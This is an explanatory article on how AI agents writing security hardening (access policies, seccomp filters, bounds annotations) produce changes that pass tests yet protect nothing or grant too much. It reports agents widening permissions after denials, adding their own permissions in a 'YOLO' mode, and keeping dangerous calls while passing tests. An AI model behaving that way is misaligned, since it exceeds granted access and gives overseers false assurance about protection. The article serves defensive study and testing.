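# How AI-generated security hardening goes wrong, and why it can look right

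## What a hardening change promises, and how the promise can be false

Security hardening means changing software or its settings so that an attack is less likely to succeed, or does less damage if it does. Administrators and programmers have done this by hand for decades, for example by switching off unused services, limiting what an account can access, and building programs with compiler options that add safety checks. Language models now write such changes too, often as agents that edit the code, run the tests and revise their own work before a person sees it. Some of these changes compile and pass every test but provide no protection, and others provide less protection than the code they replaced.

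### Hardening and patching

*Hardening* (2025), a glossary entry from the cross-industry Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), defines the term broadly as any proactive measure that reduces vulnerabilities or mitigates risk. Examples include disabling unneeded services, configuring firewalls and installing updates. The entry also quotes a narrower definition from NIST, the US standards agency, which amounts to patching vulnerabilities and turning off nonessential services.

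Both definitions include patching, but it is better to judge patches separately, because a patch comes with evidence that most hardening lacks. A patch repairs a known fault. Somebody has found an input that crashes the program or lets an attacker in, and the obvious test is to run that input again. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) describes such a test at OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service that feeds malformed inputs to open-source programs to find crashes. Since July 2026 the service has passed its findings to CodeMender, a code-repair agent from Google DeepMind. A patch goes forward only if it compiles, stops the crash and breaks no functionality test.

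A hardening change adds or tightens a protection, whether or not anyone knows of a specific vulnerability. For example, limiting the files that a web server can read guards against flaws that nobody has found yet, so there is often no crash to rerun. Whoever proposes the change claims that legitimate users will notice no difference and that an attacker can no longer do something that was possible before. The existing test suite helps check the first claim, but there is usually no existing test for the second. Even when a known exploit prompted the change, replaying it tests only one of the attacks that the change is supposed to stop.

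### The kinds of change

Policies are rules, usually kept separate from a program's main logic, that specify who or what may do which things. An access policy might let nurses read their own patients' records. A sandbox policy lists the files, network addresses or system functions that a program may use. The typical error is a rule slightly broader than intended. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) describes a model that turns "the assigned nurse" into a rule admitting every nurse.

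In C, a pointer to a block of memory does not include the block's size. With a bounds annotation, the programmer tells the compiler where to find the size, and the compiler inserts a check that stops the program if it tries to access memory past the end of the block.

Configuration fixes change settings without changing the program's code. Examples are closing a port, removing a default account, and adding a compiler option that makes the compiled program harder to attack. An added check is code that runs before a dangerous operation, for example to confirm that a file path stays inside the permitted folder.

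Many of these protections work by stopping the program. OpenSSF's *Compiler Options Hardening Guide for C and C++* (2025) says that a protected application may still crash when an attacker triggers a memory error, but that this is better than having the system compromised. So a crash during an attack can mean that the protection worked, but if the program crashes in normal use, somebody made a mistake.

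### The loop in which an agent works

An AI agent making such a change proposes an edit, builds the program, runs the tests, reads the errors and revises, until it gets some signal to stop. Anthropic's *Best practices*, written for users of its coding agent Claude Code, advises giving the agent a check that returns pass or fail, such as a test suite or the exit code of a build, so that it iterates until the check passes. Without one, "Claude stops when the work looks done." The advice is sound, and a loop with a check ought to work better than one without, but the check then determines when the work ends. Whatever an agent or reviewer takes as success is the acceptance signal, and a property that the signal does not measure has no effect on when the loop stops.

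CodeMender is a well-documented example. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) announced it on October 6, 2025, as an agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think models that patches new vulnerabilities and rewrites existing code to eliminate whole classes of vulnerability. The rewriting is hardening in the sense above, and it has included adding bounds annotations to the image library libwebp. The agent has a debugger and a code browser for tracing a fault to its cause. It can examine code and test its changes with static analysis (inspecting code without running it), fuzzing (the malformed-input method of OSS-Fuzz), differential testing (comparing how two versions behave) and solvers that answer logical questions about code. When one of its annotations causes a compilation error or a test failure, it reads the error and tries again.

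One of the validation steps is an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. Popa and Flynn show the agent modifying a function and then calling a judge to check functional equivalence, meaning that the new function still does what the old one did. The judge detects a failure, and the agent uses the feedback to correct its work. This check helps prevent broken code, but it is weak evidence of protection, because a hardening change that does nothing is also equivalent to the original. A working protection should behave differently from the old code on an attacker's inputs and the same on all others.

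A judge also tends to see only part of the program. *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a short C function that copies the field `a` of a structure into a pointer, overwrites the structure with zeros, and returns the first number found through the pointer. The function always returns zero if `a` is an array stored inside the structure. If `a` is a pointer to memory elsewhere, the zeros never reach that memory and the function may return something else. A model that sees only the function can't tell how `a` is defined, so it has to assume one definition or the other. Judgements about hardening often depend on facts of this sort, such as the true size of a buffer that another file allocates.

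As of October 2025, human researchers reviewed every CodeMender patch as the last step before submission. Over the previous six months, the team had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, including some with as many as 4.5 million lines of code. The announcement does not include the number of attempted or rejected patches, so readers cannot calculate a success rate.

Google opened CodeMender to its cloud customers in July 2026 (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026, *Now in preview*). The agent builds an exploit and runs it in an isolated environment to confirm that a flaw is real. The customer's own developers now review and approve each patch. They have little published evidence to rely on, since Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview* states that the company publishes no formal evaluations by programming language.

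### Needed, permitted and harmful behaviour

Three sets make it easier to see what such a loop can and cannot detect. Let N be the behaviour that a program needs in legitimate use, P the behaviour that the change permits, and H the behaviour that would be harmful. The change does its job when P contains all of N and nothing from H:

N ⊆ P and P ∩ H = ∅

An ordinary test exercises some piece of N. If that piece lies outside P, the program stops with an error and the test fails. If P overlaps H, the overlap doesn't make any ordinary test fail, because ordinary tests do not try harmful actions such as stealing a password file. The program still works as its users expect, so the harmful path can go unnoticed until somebody uses it.

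Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made this observation in a 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles*, a set of lecture slides. Errors that create unwanted access paths go unnoticed in normal use, they wrote, because normal use rarely includes attempts to take those paths. They concluded that a protection mechanism should be small and simple enough for people to inspect line by line. Another of their principles, which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, is to refuse access by default and grant it explicitly. A mistake in such a system tends to refuse legitimate access, which people notice quickly. If a system instead allows everything except listed exceptions, a mistake tends to allow access that should be refused, and people may not notice.

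An agent's loop can undo the benefit of that rule. Suppose a photo service runs on a machine with 1,000 files. It needs 20 of them, and another 50 hold keys and customer records that would do harm if an attacker read them. An agent drafts a sandbox policy that permits 16 of the 20 needed files. The test suite has 18 tests, each opening a different needed file. Sixteen of the tests open the permitted files, and the other two fail with a "permission denied" error. The four needed files missing from the policy are all in one folder of 400 files, which also contains 30 of the 50 sensitive files. The agent now has several ways to make the errors stop.

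| The agent's repair | Files permitted | Needed files permitted (of 20) | Harmful files permitted (of 50) | Tests passed (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two files named in the errors | 18 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Add the whole folder | 416 | 20 | 30 | 18 |
| Permit everything | 1,000 | 20 | 50 | 18 |
| Add exactly the four missing files | 20 | 20 | 0 | 18 |

The test results are identical in all four rows, so the loop would stop at any of them. With the 18-file policy, the service will sooner or later need one of the two files it still lacks. Somebody will report the failure, and the agent will repair the policy again, this time perhaps by allowing the whole folder. The folder policy and the permit-everything policy never produce an error, so nothing prompts anyone to narrow them. Over many changes, policies drift toward being too permissive because only the overly strict ones get corrected.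 This can happen even if the agent has no preference for loose rules, as long as it sometimes chooses a wide repair and nothing reverses it.

In practice, the strength of the drift depends on the agent and the check. A capable model with clear instructions may well add the four files and stop there. Tools such as fuzzing also reach outside N, so a loop that includes them has some chance of finding the overlap. The most direct remedy is a negative test, which attempts a forbidden action and passes only if the system blocks it. In the example, a negative test on one randomly chosen harmful file would expose the folder policy 60% of the time, and tests on three different harmful files would expose it about 94% of the time.

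Tightening without regard to N doesn't work either. *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining*, a 2025 paper on extracting policies from access records, uses separate measures for the two errors. Precision falls when a policy grants unauthorised access, and recall falls when it refuses legitimate requests. If most requests should be refused, a policy that refuses everything has high overall accuracy but zero recall.

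Sometimes N and H overlap. For example, a backup program has to read the customer records that an attacker would most like to copy. No list of permitted files can then satisfy both conditions, so the protection has to restrict something more specific than file access, such as where the program may send what it reads.

### Four outcomes, and which of them show

Comparing P with N, with H and with what the program permitted before the change gives four possible outcomes.

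| Outcome | What the change permits | What ordinary tests show on the day of the merge |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | All needed behaviour, no harmful behaviour | All pass |
| Too strict | Not all of the needed behaviour | Failures, if a test covers the missing part |
| Too weak | Some harmful behaviour that the change was supposed to block | All pass |
| Inert | Exactly what the program permitted before | All pass |

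When a hardening change is merged, a mistake can show up only if it makes the change too strict, and only where the tests cover it. A change can also be too strict and too weak at once, for example when a policy names the wrong folder. The agent will then see the excessive strictness and fix only that.

Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, make a similar distinction for AI-written repairs. They call a patch an explicit failure if it does not parse or fails the available functional checks. A silent failure parses and passes those checks but still leaves or introduces a vulnerability. They look for such vulnerabilities with a static security scanner, an exploitability score and manual review. In one case, an agent had to repair code that built a shell command from outside input, which let attackers inject their own commands. The agent added a length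 check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The patch passed the tests because they used only harmless inputs, but attackers could still inject commands short enough to pass the length check.

An access policy can be valid and still be wrong. *Reparo* (2026), a system that generates policies from a project's code, uses the errors a validator reports to repair them. After repair, 99–100% of its policies are valid, but validity doesn't show whether they make the expected decisions, so the evaluation measures that separately. Asking the model to explain a policy may not help much. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) found that models could explain a policy consistently and still fail to reconstruct an equivalent one, and small deviations of that kind can silently grant too much access.

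Inert protection can be the hardest outcome to spot by reading, because the line in the source is correct. The OpenSSF compiler guide recommends the option `-D_FORTIFY_SOURCE=3`, which adds checks around risky uses of the C library, but the option requires optimisation of at least level `-O1` and adds nothing in a build without it. Most such options also protect only code compiled with them, so a prebuilt library linked into the program gains no protection. When a build command sets the same option twice, the later setting usually takes effect, so a weaker value later in the command can override a stronger one. In each case the build succeeds and the program runs as it did before. The merge has added false assurance, the belief that a protection works when it is absent, inert or weaker than stated, and the next person to read the build file has every reason to share that belief.

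## Access and sandbox policies left too permissive

An authorisation policy determines which requests a system allows. A request has four parts: the principal (who is asking), the action (what they want to do), the resource (what they want to do it to) and the context (circumstances such as the time or the network). Policies can be written in Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, an open-source tool that Kubernetes, Terraform and other infrastructure software can use. Cedar is a more restricted language, so a solver can compare two Cedar policies mathematically. The large cloud providers have their own languages for identity and access management (IAM), the rules about which accounts may use which cloud resources.

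A sandbox policy limits a program rather than a user. On Linux, a program must make a system call to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, use the network or start another program. Seccomp lets a process install a filter, usually a list of permitted calls, which the kernel checks on every call. *SysComb* (2026), a paper on finer filtering of this kind, explains that child processes inherit the filter and that a process can tighten it later but never relax it. AppArmor and SELinux instead restrict programs through policies that an administrator writes outside the program's code.

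These mechanisms differ in how they treat a request that no rule mentions, and in what happens when rules conflict.

| Mechanism | No rule matches | One rule allows, another forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Refuse | Refuse |
| AWS IAM | Refuse | Refuse |
| Rego | The default that the author wrote, or no answer at all if there is none | Depends on how the author combined the rules |
| Seccomp | The filter's default action, which can be "allow" | If a process has several filters, the strictest result wins |

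### Conditions lost in translation

A model that turns a written requirement into a policy can lose part of the requirement on the way. Take the sentence "Customers may cancel their own pending orders." This Rego policy looks like a fair translation:

```rego
package orders

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.action == "cancel"
    input.resource.type == "order"
    input.subject.role == "customer"
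    input.resource.status == "pending"
}
```

Every line inside the braces must hold for the rule to allow a request. The policy refuses by default, checks the customer's role and checks that the order is pending. Nothing in it corresponds to the words "their own". If a customer named Ana asks to cancel a pending order that belongs to Ben, the policy allows it. An ordinary test, in which Ana cancels her own order, passes. The negative test sends Ana's request for Ben's order:

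```rego
test_cannot_cancel_another_customers_order if {
    not allow with input as {
        "subject": {"id": "ana", "role": "customer"},
        "action": "cancel",
        "resource": {"type": "order", "owner": "ben", "status": "pending"}
    }
}
```

This test fails against the policy above and passes once the author adds the line `input.resource.owner == input.subject.id`. The request in the test should be legitimate in every respect except ownership. If Ben's order had already shipped, the status line would deny the request, and the test would pass even without the ownership line.

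Models can drop time limits and approval requirements in the same way. In SecurityWeek's *Silent Drift*, Vatsal Gupta, a security engineer at Apple who studies AI-written policies, describes models that turn time windows and approvals into static rules, so temporary access becomes permanent.

Exceptions are another weak point. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, describe a company that lets its finance managers issue payments only during business hours. The invoice normally has to be approved first, but managers on the corporate network are exempt from that. A natural-looking Cedar policy has one rule for the normal case, with all the conditions, and a second rule that lets a finance manager on the corporate network issue payments. Each rule looks reasonable by itself, but Cedar allows a request if any `permit` rule matches and no `forbid` rule does. The second rule doesn't mention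 business hours, so a manager on the corporate network can issue a payment at midnight. One correct fix is to add a `forbid` rule for all payments outside business hours, which overrides both `permit` rules.

An access policy can become too permissive before anyone writes a rule, if the schema records a person's role but not what that role applies to. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a music-sharing app whose requirements let band members download an album's tracks. Cedar policies can refer only to the types and attributes in a schema. If the schema just gives each user a role such as "band member", the natural rule checks for that role, and a member of any band can download the album. The right schema links each track to an album, each album to a band, and each band to its members. Checks on the finished policy can't find the mistake, because they use the same schema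 and can't distinguish members of the album's band from members of other bands. Someone has to notice it while reviewing the schema.

The missing deny rule is harder to see because the faulty policy looks strict. For example, given the requirement "Contractors may not delete invoices", a model might write only `default allow := false`. By itself, this file refuses every request. But if another file in the same package allows finance staff to delete invoices, a contractor on the finance staff can delete them too. A default in Rego only supplies a value when no rule has produced one, so it can't override an allow rule. The prohibition needs a `deny` rule that either the allow rule or the application checks. A policy with no default has a different problem, because Rego returns "undefined" for requests that match no rule, and an application that treats anything other than an explicit refusal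 as permission will let them through.

### Widening after a denial

A policy that starts out correct or too strict can also become too broad when someone repairs it. When a denial stops legitimate work, the quickest fix is to allow whatever the system refused. The utility `audit2allow` has done this since long before language models, turning the denials in an SELinux log into rules that permit the same actions. *SEPAL* (2021), a study of customised SELinux policies on Android, examined 7,111 rules it had classified as unregulated and found that 692 relied on coarse groupings. One rule let every process on the phone read link files in the system directories that describe every other process. The paper suggests that this could happen when a policy writer simply accepts the output of `audit2allow`.

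According to *CloudFix* (2025), a paper on automated policy repair, cloud administrators commonly grant every action on Amazon's storage service, written `s3:*`, to avoid unintended denials, and plan to narrow the rule later. The paper calls this risky. When an AI agent grants the access, there may be no person who remembers to narrow it. *AC4A* (2026), an access control system for agents, has four modes for handling a denial. In the most cautious mode, the agent asks the user for permission. In the mode named YOLO, the agent adds permissions itself, which the paper calls "not secure at all beyond logging that the agent added permissions".

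Policies end up too permissive partly because an "access denied" message doesn't show whether the denial was a mistake, and an agent trying to finish its task will usually assume it was. Vatsa and colleagues therefore designed AutoCedar to separate mistaken denials from correct ones. Before a model writes the policy, a person or a second model approves a set of small conditions, from which the system calculates floors (requests that the policy must allow) and ceilings (limits on what it may allow). A solver checks each draft against them. If the draft breaks a ceiling, the model is told to tighten it and shown a specific request that the draft wrongly allows. When the researchers deleted the music app's rule against downloading tracks under embargo, the solver returned a request in which the album's producer downloads one.

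GPT-5.5 met every check on 85 of 100 test tasks when it wrote the policy once from the description and schema. A loop with the solver's ordinary error messages raised this to 94, and a loop with the directed feedback raised it to 100. Zhou and colleagues found a larger effect with smaller models that they had trained to write Cedar. One round of repair raised the share of correct policies by 19 to 31 percentage points when the models were told which checks had failed and given counterexamples, but by 2 to 7 points when they were told only that the policy had failed. Both results depend on having a correct set of limits to check against, which an agent working from an application's ordinary tests doesn't have.

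### Turning a trace into a sandbox

The same shortcut is easy to take with system-call filters, because the Linux tool `strace` lists every call a program makes. In *Playing in the Sandbox* (Alhindi and Hallett, 2025), seven developers with seccomp experience had an hour to sandbox a 115-line C program that checks whether a port on a remote server is open, logs the result to a file, and renames the file when it gets too large.

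One developer, P5, ran the program under `strace`, pasted the output into ChatGPT and asked for a filter. The first filter had "allow" as its default action, so its list of permitted calls had no effect. P5 noticed this quickly and changed the default to killing the program. The filter then killed the program after a few rounds, when it tried to rename its log, because the trace had ended before the first rename. After a hint from the researchers, P5 found the missing call.

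The final filter permitted 26 calls, while three other participants needed 9 to 11. Fifteen of P5's calls were unnecessary, including `execv`, which starts another program. The researchers concluded that an attacker who exploited the program could run new processes, communicate over the network, and read and write files. The unnecessary calls came from the trace, which starts at launch and so includes loading the program and setting up its memory. P5 installed the filter after those steps, just before the main loop. The filter also did not permit the call that the program uses to exit after an error.

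ChatGPT doesn't explain all of this, because P7 wrote a filter by hand from a similar trace and permitted 27 calls, including the same unnecessary ones. Both developers treated the trace as a list of what the program needs, but it only shows what the program did during one run. The more careful participants matched each call to a part of the program before permitting it, and P1 compiled the program in a way that removed most of the loading calls from the trace. P5 also took longer than any other participant who finished. A study of seven people can't show how often this happens, but it shows how developers can turn a list of observed calls into a list of permissions without deciding that the program should have them.

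### How often models write broad policies

*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, co-authored by Gupta, measured several of these errors in Rego. It used the 372 sentences that name a subject, an action and a resource from a published collection of 485 access-control sentences. Claude translated each sentence in two ways. The baseline was a single prompt that asked for valid Rego that denies access by default. The paper's method split each sentence into its parts, checked them against a list of valid terms, and generated the policy. It then returned compiler and style errors to the model for up to three rounds and ran generated tests.

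A policy counted as correct if it compiled, passed the style checker, and passed positive and negative tests. The baseline produced correct policies for 15.3% of the sentences and the new method for 50.3%. Most of the baseline's failures were refusals, and it returned a policy for only 77 sentences. On those 77, the baseline was correct 74.0% of the time and the new method 90.9%.

The results for the protections themselves come from small subsets of the 77:

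| Protection that the sentence calls for | Present with a single prompt | Present with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Active deny rule | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Ownership condition ("their own") | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Status condition ("pending") | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

The paper reports that the baseline got 62.5% of deny policies wrong (5 of 8) and omitted 60% of ownership conditions (3 of 5) and 44% of status conditions (4 of 9). For the deny policies, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 91%. The paper also says that its safeguards reduced these failures to zero, but one of the eight deny policies still lacked its rule. The new method searches each sentence for phrases such as "their own" and sends the policy back if the matching condition is missing. The evaluation then looks for the same condition, so the perfect scores for ownership and status show only that the safeguard works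 for the phrases it recognises. The safeguard doesn't cover time limits, which the paper lists as future work.

More worryingly, at least two faulty policies must have passed their negative tests, since 74 of the 77 baseline policies passed and five of the 77 lacked a required deny rule. A weakness in the paper's test generator could cause this. When the request in a negative test satisfies all the policy's conditions, a repair step changes the request so that it breaks one of them. The policy then refuses the request, and the test passes. But the repair step can only break conditions that the policy contains. In the order example, it could change the order's status to "shipped", and the missing ownership check would stay hidden. A negative test has to come from the requirement, and the paper describes a plan to generate tests separately from policies.

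Zhou and colleagues avoided this weakness by using a solver, which checks all possible requests instead of a few examples. They asked GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 to write one Cedar policy for each of 375 scenarios, without feedback from the solver.

| Model | Valid Cedar | Passed every check | "Too permissive" checks failed | "Too strict" checks failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% | 33.6% | 35.7% | 20.3% |
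| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 30.7% | 39.6% | 12.4% |

Both models wrongly permitted access more often than they wrongly refused it, even though no denials had prompted them to loosen the policies. Widening a policy after a denial therefore adds to a tendency already present in the first draft. However, the scenarios are synthetic and combine conditions and exceptions in ways that make mistakes likely. GPT-5.5 also helped generate the checks, so some failures may reflect a different reading of an ambiguous requirement. In AutoCedar's own evaluation, GPT-6-Luna wrote policies directly for 200 cases, and 66% were equivalent to reference policies compiled by a separate, deterministic program. With AutoCedar's checks, the figure was 89%. The difference between a third and two thirds suggests that the rate depends heavily on the task and that neither number would predict the error rate in a particular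 company's policies.

Vague instructions can lead a model to write cloud policies that are too broad. Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025), in *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write AWS policies and compared them with 47 reference policies, most of them from posts on AWS user forums. When the prompt was a loose description in English, most of the generated policies allowed some requests that the reference refused and refused others that it allowed. The researchers inspected the generated policies and found them too broad. A structured notation that named each user, action and resource gave more precise policies in most cases. In a separate experiment, the prompt listed between 35 and 180 requests with the correct decision for each, but the resulting policies decided only 83.8% of them correctly on average. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these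 rates are weak evidence about current models.

A reviewer can check whether a finished policy allows a particular request by running the request through the policy engine, which gives the exact answer with very little compute. Asking a model is less reliable. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* tested this with 20 requests per policy, half of which the policy allowed. The reasoning models predicted the decision correctly 59% to 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

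Developers often write flawed access policies too. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026), a study of serverless applications (programs that run as small functions on a cloud provider's machines), found a wildcard permission such as "all actions" in 184 applications, or 23.3%. Only 52 applications gave each function its own policy, as cloud security guidance recommends, and many of those policies were also broader than necessary. *Reparo* examined 228 code repositories and found that between 40.6% and 55.7% of the developers' policies, depending on the language, failed the official validator. Reparo's generated policies agreed with its test requests 98% to nearly 100% of the time in OpenFGA, a language built on relationships between users and objects, but only 82% to 87% in Cedar and 76% to 80% in Rego. A second model wrote the tests from the same code and documentation, so the two models could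 share a misunderstanding. The agreement rates also don't separate excess access from wrongful refusals.

### Policies that never take effect

A correct policy has no effect if the component responsible for loading it doesn't do so. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, examined five products that run AI-written code in isolation, each with its default settings. They checked the running processes for protections such as seccomp and AppArmor, and read the source code to see whether an operator could add the missing ones.

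gVisor places a substitute kernel between the sandboxed program and the real one. Like other container systems, it reads a standard specification file that describes how to run the container and has a field for an AppArmor profile, but gVisor's runtime, `runsc`, removes that field. An agent could write a good profile and name it in the right place, and the profile would still not confine gVisor's process, so anyone who counts it as a protection is mistaken. An operator would have to patch the source code to change this. The sandbox may still be strong, because gVisor has other defences, including its own seccomp filter. Of 14 kernel features that the researchers associate with known attacks, a program inside gVisor could reach five, the fewest of any product they tested.

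Daytona, another of the five, runs code in containers and hardcodes the setting `Privileged: true`, which disables Docker's default seccomp profile and AppArmor. The researchers found no seccomp filter on any of the 15 threads they inspected, and concluded that an operator could not add one without changing Daytona's code.

A process's `/proc` directory shows whether it has a seccomp filter, where mode 2 means a filter is active and mode 0 means there is none. The check has to cover every thread. In a third product, Arrakis, the main thread was in mode 0 but the other 32 threads had filters, so an earlier check that read only the main thread wrongly classified the product as lacking this protection. A check can also wrongly suggest that a product is protected, because mode 2 shows only that a filter exists. P5's first filter, which allowed everything by default, would have shown mode 2.

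Attempting a forbidden action in the running system avoids both problems. In Alhindi and Hallett's study, P2 wrote a filter that limited how much data the program could write at once, then made the program write more than the limit. The write succeeded because P2 had written the function that installs the filter but had forgotten to call it. For a Rego policy, the equivalent test is sending the forbidden request to the deployed application. The unit test in the order example runs only the policy engine, so it would pass even if the application never queried the policy.

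### Policies that are too tight, and broad rules that make sense

An overly strict policy does harm directly, for example when a hospital system refuses a doctor a record they need. It can also leave a system less protected, because people under pressure turn off whatever is blocking them. SELinux's permissive mode and AppArmor's complain mode record violations without stopping them, and an administrator with a broken service can switch to either with a single command. The policy file doesn't change, so a later reader may not notice that the system no longer enforces it.

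Developers also write looser rules from the start because they fear breakage. Several participants in the seccomp study chose not to restrict system call arguments because later changes to the program might break the filter. One participant, P3, gave the example of a server moving to a newer version of the Internet Protocol, which would mean changing the filter again.

Loosening a policy is sometimes the right repair. In one AutoCedar run, the first draft blocked a conference reviewer from reading their own submitted review. After receiving feedback to loosen the policy, the model wrote a second draft that passed all 79 checks. This was safe because the model had to stay under the ceilings on access while it added the missing permission.

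A broad rule is a reasonable first step if it is narrower than what it replaces and still blocks the most damaging actions. Docker's default seccomp profile, for example, unconditionally allows 361 system calls, far more than a typical program needs, but it blocks several dozen others and works for so many programs that Docker can apply it by default. Extra permissions can also be harmless. In the seccomp study, P3 permitted 22 calls, partly to cover variants that other processors or libraries use for the same operations. An attacker gains little from a second way to open a file if the filter already permits the first.

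A process can also add seccomp filters as it runs to tighten its restrictions. For example, a program can install a broad filter at launch that permits the setup calls, then add a narrower one before its main loop. The first filter has to permit the call that installs the second.

In other systems, the narrowing usually relies on logs. *KubeGuard* (2025) used GPT-4o to write and refine configurations for Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, from logs of what the containers had done. When the model refined existing rules about which services may communicate, its precision was 0.99 and its recall 0.94. When it wrote such rules from scratch, the figures were 0.945 and 0.926, and it sometimes allowed access that the logs did not justify, particularly to shared services such as databases. Like a trace from `strace`, logs only cover what ran during the recording, so a week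 of records can miss a monthly job. An organisation that plans to start with broad access and narrow it later should record for long enough to include such jobs and assign someone to do the narrowing.

Starting with broad permissions is hardest to justify where a single misuse can't be undone. Granting `s3:*` on a store of customer records lets the holder delete them or make them public, and narrowing the rule a week later won't recall copies that someone has already made. *Reparo* describes a 2023 incident in which Microsoft researchers published a download link for one dataset. The link's token granted full control of an internal storage account and exposed 38 terabytes of sensitive data.

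## Bounds annotations that compile but state the wrong size

Bounds annotations deal with mistakes in how a program uses its own memory, whereas access and sandbox policies limit what it can reach. A C pointer doesn't include the size of the memory block it points to, so a program can write past the end of the block and overwrite whatever lies next to it, which is called a buffer overflow. An attacker who controls the extra bytes may be able to change a neighbouring value, such as a flag that marks a user as an administrator or the address of the next function to run. Reading past the end is dangerous too, because it can reveal nearby passwords or keys.

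### How a count becomes a check

Many C structures end in an array whose length the program chooses only when it allocates the structure. Oracle's *Improving GCC Buffer Overflow Detection for C Flexible Array Members* describes the standard form, the *flexible array member*, which programmers declare with empty brackets as the last member of the structure. Another field usually records the number of elements, but the C language does not connect that field to the array. The `counted_by` attribute does:

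```c
struct readings {
    size_t count;
    int values[] __attribute__((counted_by(count)));
};
```

The attribute adds no checks by itself. It supplies a count that two other features use. The array-bounds sanitizer, a compiler option, compares the index with `count` before each access such as `r->values[i]`. "Fortified" versions of copying functions such as `memcpy` call a compiler built-in, `__builtin_dynamic_object_size`, to get the size of the destination, and block a copy that would not fit. *The counted_by attribute*, a guide by Gustavo Silva, a Linux developer who has added many of these annotations, lists the settings that turn the checks on: `CONFIG_UBSAN_BOUNDS` and `CONFIG_FORTIFY_SOURCE` in the Linux kernel, and `-D_FORTIFY_SOURCE=3` for fortified copies in ordinary programs. Without any of these settings, the annotation compiles but is never used.

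### One buffer and three counts

Suppose a program allocates a `readings` structure with room for 10 integers and sets `count`. With the sanitizer on, it then accesses index 9 (the last valid element) and index 11 (past the end).

| Value of `count` | Access at index 9 | Access at index 11 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No annotation | Allowed | Allowed | No protection |
| 8 | Stopped | Stopped | Too strict |
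| 10 | Allowed | Stopped | Effective |
| 12 | Allowed | Allowed | Too weak |

A count of 8 breaks the program as soon as it uses the array's last two elements, so an ordinary test may catch the mistake. A count of 12 passes every ordinary test, because a correct program never goes past index 9. Fortified functions such as `memcpy` use the same count. With four-byte integers, the largest copy that `memcpy` will make into the array is 32, 40 or 48 bytes for counts of 8, 10 or 12.

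A test that deliberately writes past the end can still miss a count that is too high if it only checks for a crash, because memory allocators often round requests up. The example structure takes 48 bytes, and Linux's general-purpose allocator would normally place it in a 64-byte slot. A write to index 11 would then land in unused space and damage nothing, but the same mistake in a structure that filled its slot would corrupt neighbouring memory. The test should therefore check that the bounds check fires, and it should try the indices on either side of the boundary. If the program can access index 9 and the check stops it at index 10, the count must be exactly 10. A test that only tried index 11 would also pass with a count of 11, which allows access to one element too many.

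### When the count replaces a better number

The fortified functions sometimes get a buffer's size without any annotation, because compilers can determine how many bytes a call to `malloc` returns. C compilers represent this information as an attribute called `alloc_size`. In a discussion of the patch *[Clang] Fix __builtin_dynamic_object_size off by 4*, the Clang developers Eli Friedman (2024) and Bill Wendling (2024) explained that Clang uses the allocation size when an array has no `counted_by`.

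If the array does have the `counted_by` attribute, the compiler uses the count instead of the size from `alloc_size`. Kees Cook (2025), who maintains much of Linux's hardening code, confirmed this on the kernel mailing list and added that `alloc_size` generally works only within the function that makes the allocation.

A count that is too high can remove a check that was correct. On a typical 64-bit machine, one of GCC's own tests allocates 19 bytes, enough for a 9-byte header and an array of 10 characters, and then sets the count to 20. A query for the size of the array returns 20, more than the whole allocation. A query for the size of the structure returns 19, so GCC has the correct allocation size but doesn't apply it to the array. Without the annotation, fortification would stop a `memcpy` of 15 characters into the array, but with it the copy writes five bytes past the end. A comment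 in the test describes the mismatch as a user error and a compiler warning as future work.

The loss affects only copies in the allocating function, or in code that the compiler merges into it. In other functions the compiler has no allocation to look at, so an unannotated array gets no check at all, and there even a wrong count does some good. For the 10-element buffer, the limits on a fortified copy are:

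| Where the copy happens | No annotation | Count of 12 | Count of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the allocating function | 10 elements | 12 elements | 10 elements |
| In another function | No limit | 12 elements | 10 elements |

The first row matters because programs often fill a new buffer right after allocating it. For accesses by index, a count that is too high is no worse than no annotation, because the array-bounds sanitizer skips flexible arrays that have none.

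Neither compiler checks that the count is true. LLVM's *[Clang] Implement the 'counted_by' attribute*, the change that added the attribute to Clang, makes the programmer responsible for ensuring that the array always has at least `count` elements. One of its examples allocates `count` elements and then stores `count + 42` in the field, after which an out-of-bounds access can go undetected. Another adds 42 to the field later, just before an access. The compiler uses the latest value in the field, so any new assignment changes the limit. Google's *Bounds Checking Flexible Array Members* (2024) adds that the count may change but must never exceed the number of elements in the original allocation.

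A count could become too high in ordinary ways. A field might hold the size in bytes where the annotation needs a number of elements. With 40 in the field, the example program could access 40 integers in a buffer made for 10, reaching 120 bytes past the end. A program might also shrink a buffer and leave the old count in place. If the annotation is on a pointer, a program that moves the pointer forward three elements without reducing the count can then reach three elements past the end.

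### What -fbounds-safety checks

Clang's `-fbounds-safety` extension tests the count itself. As LLVM's *-fbounds-safety*, the design document, explains, a pointer variable inside a function becomes a *wide pointer*, which stores the limits of its buffer as well as the address. When the program saves the pointer and its count in a structure, the compiler can compare them. The inserted check amounts to this:

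```c
if (upper(new_buf) - new_buf < new_count) trap();
```

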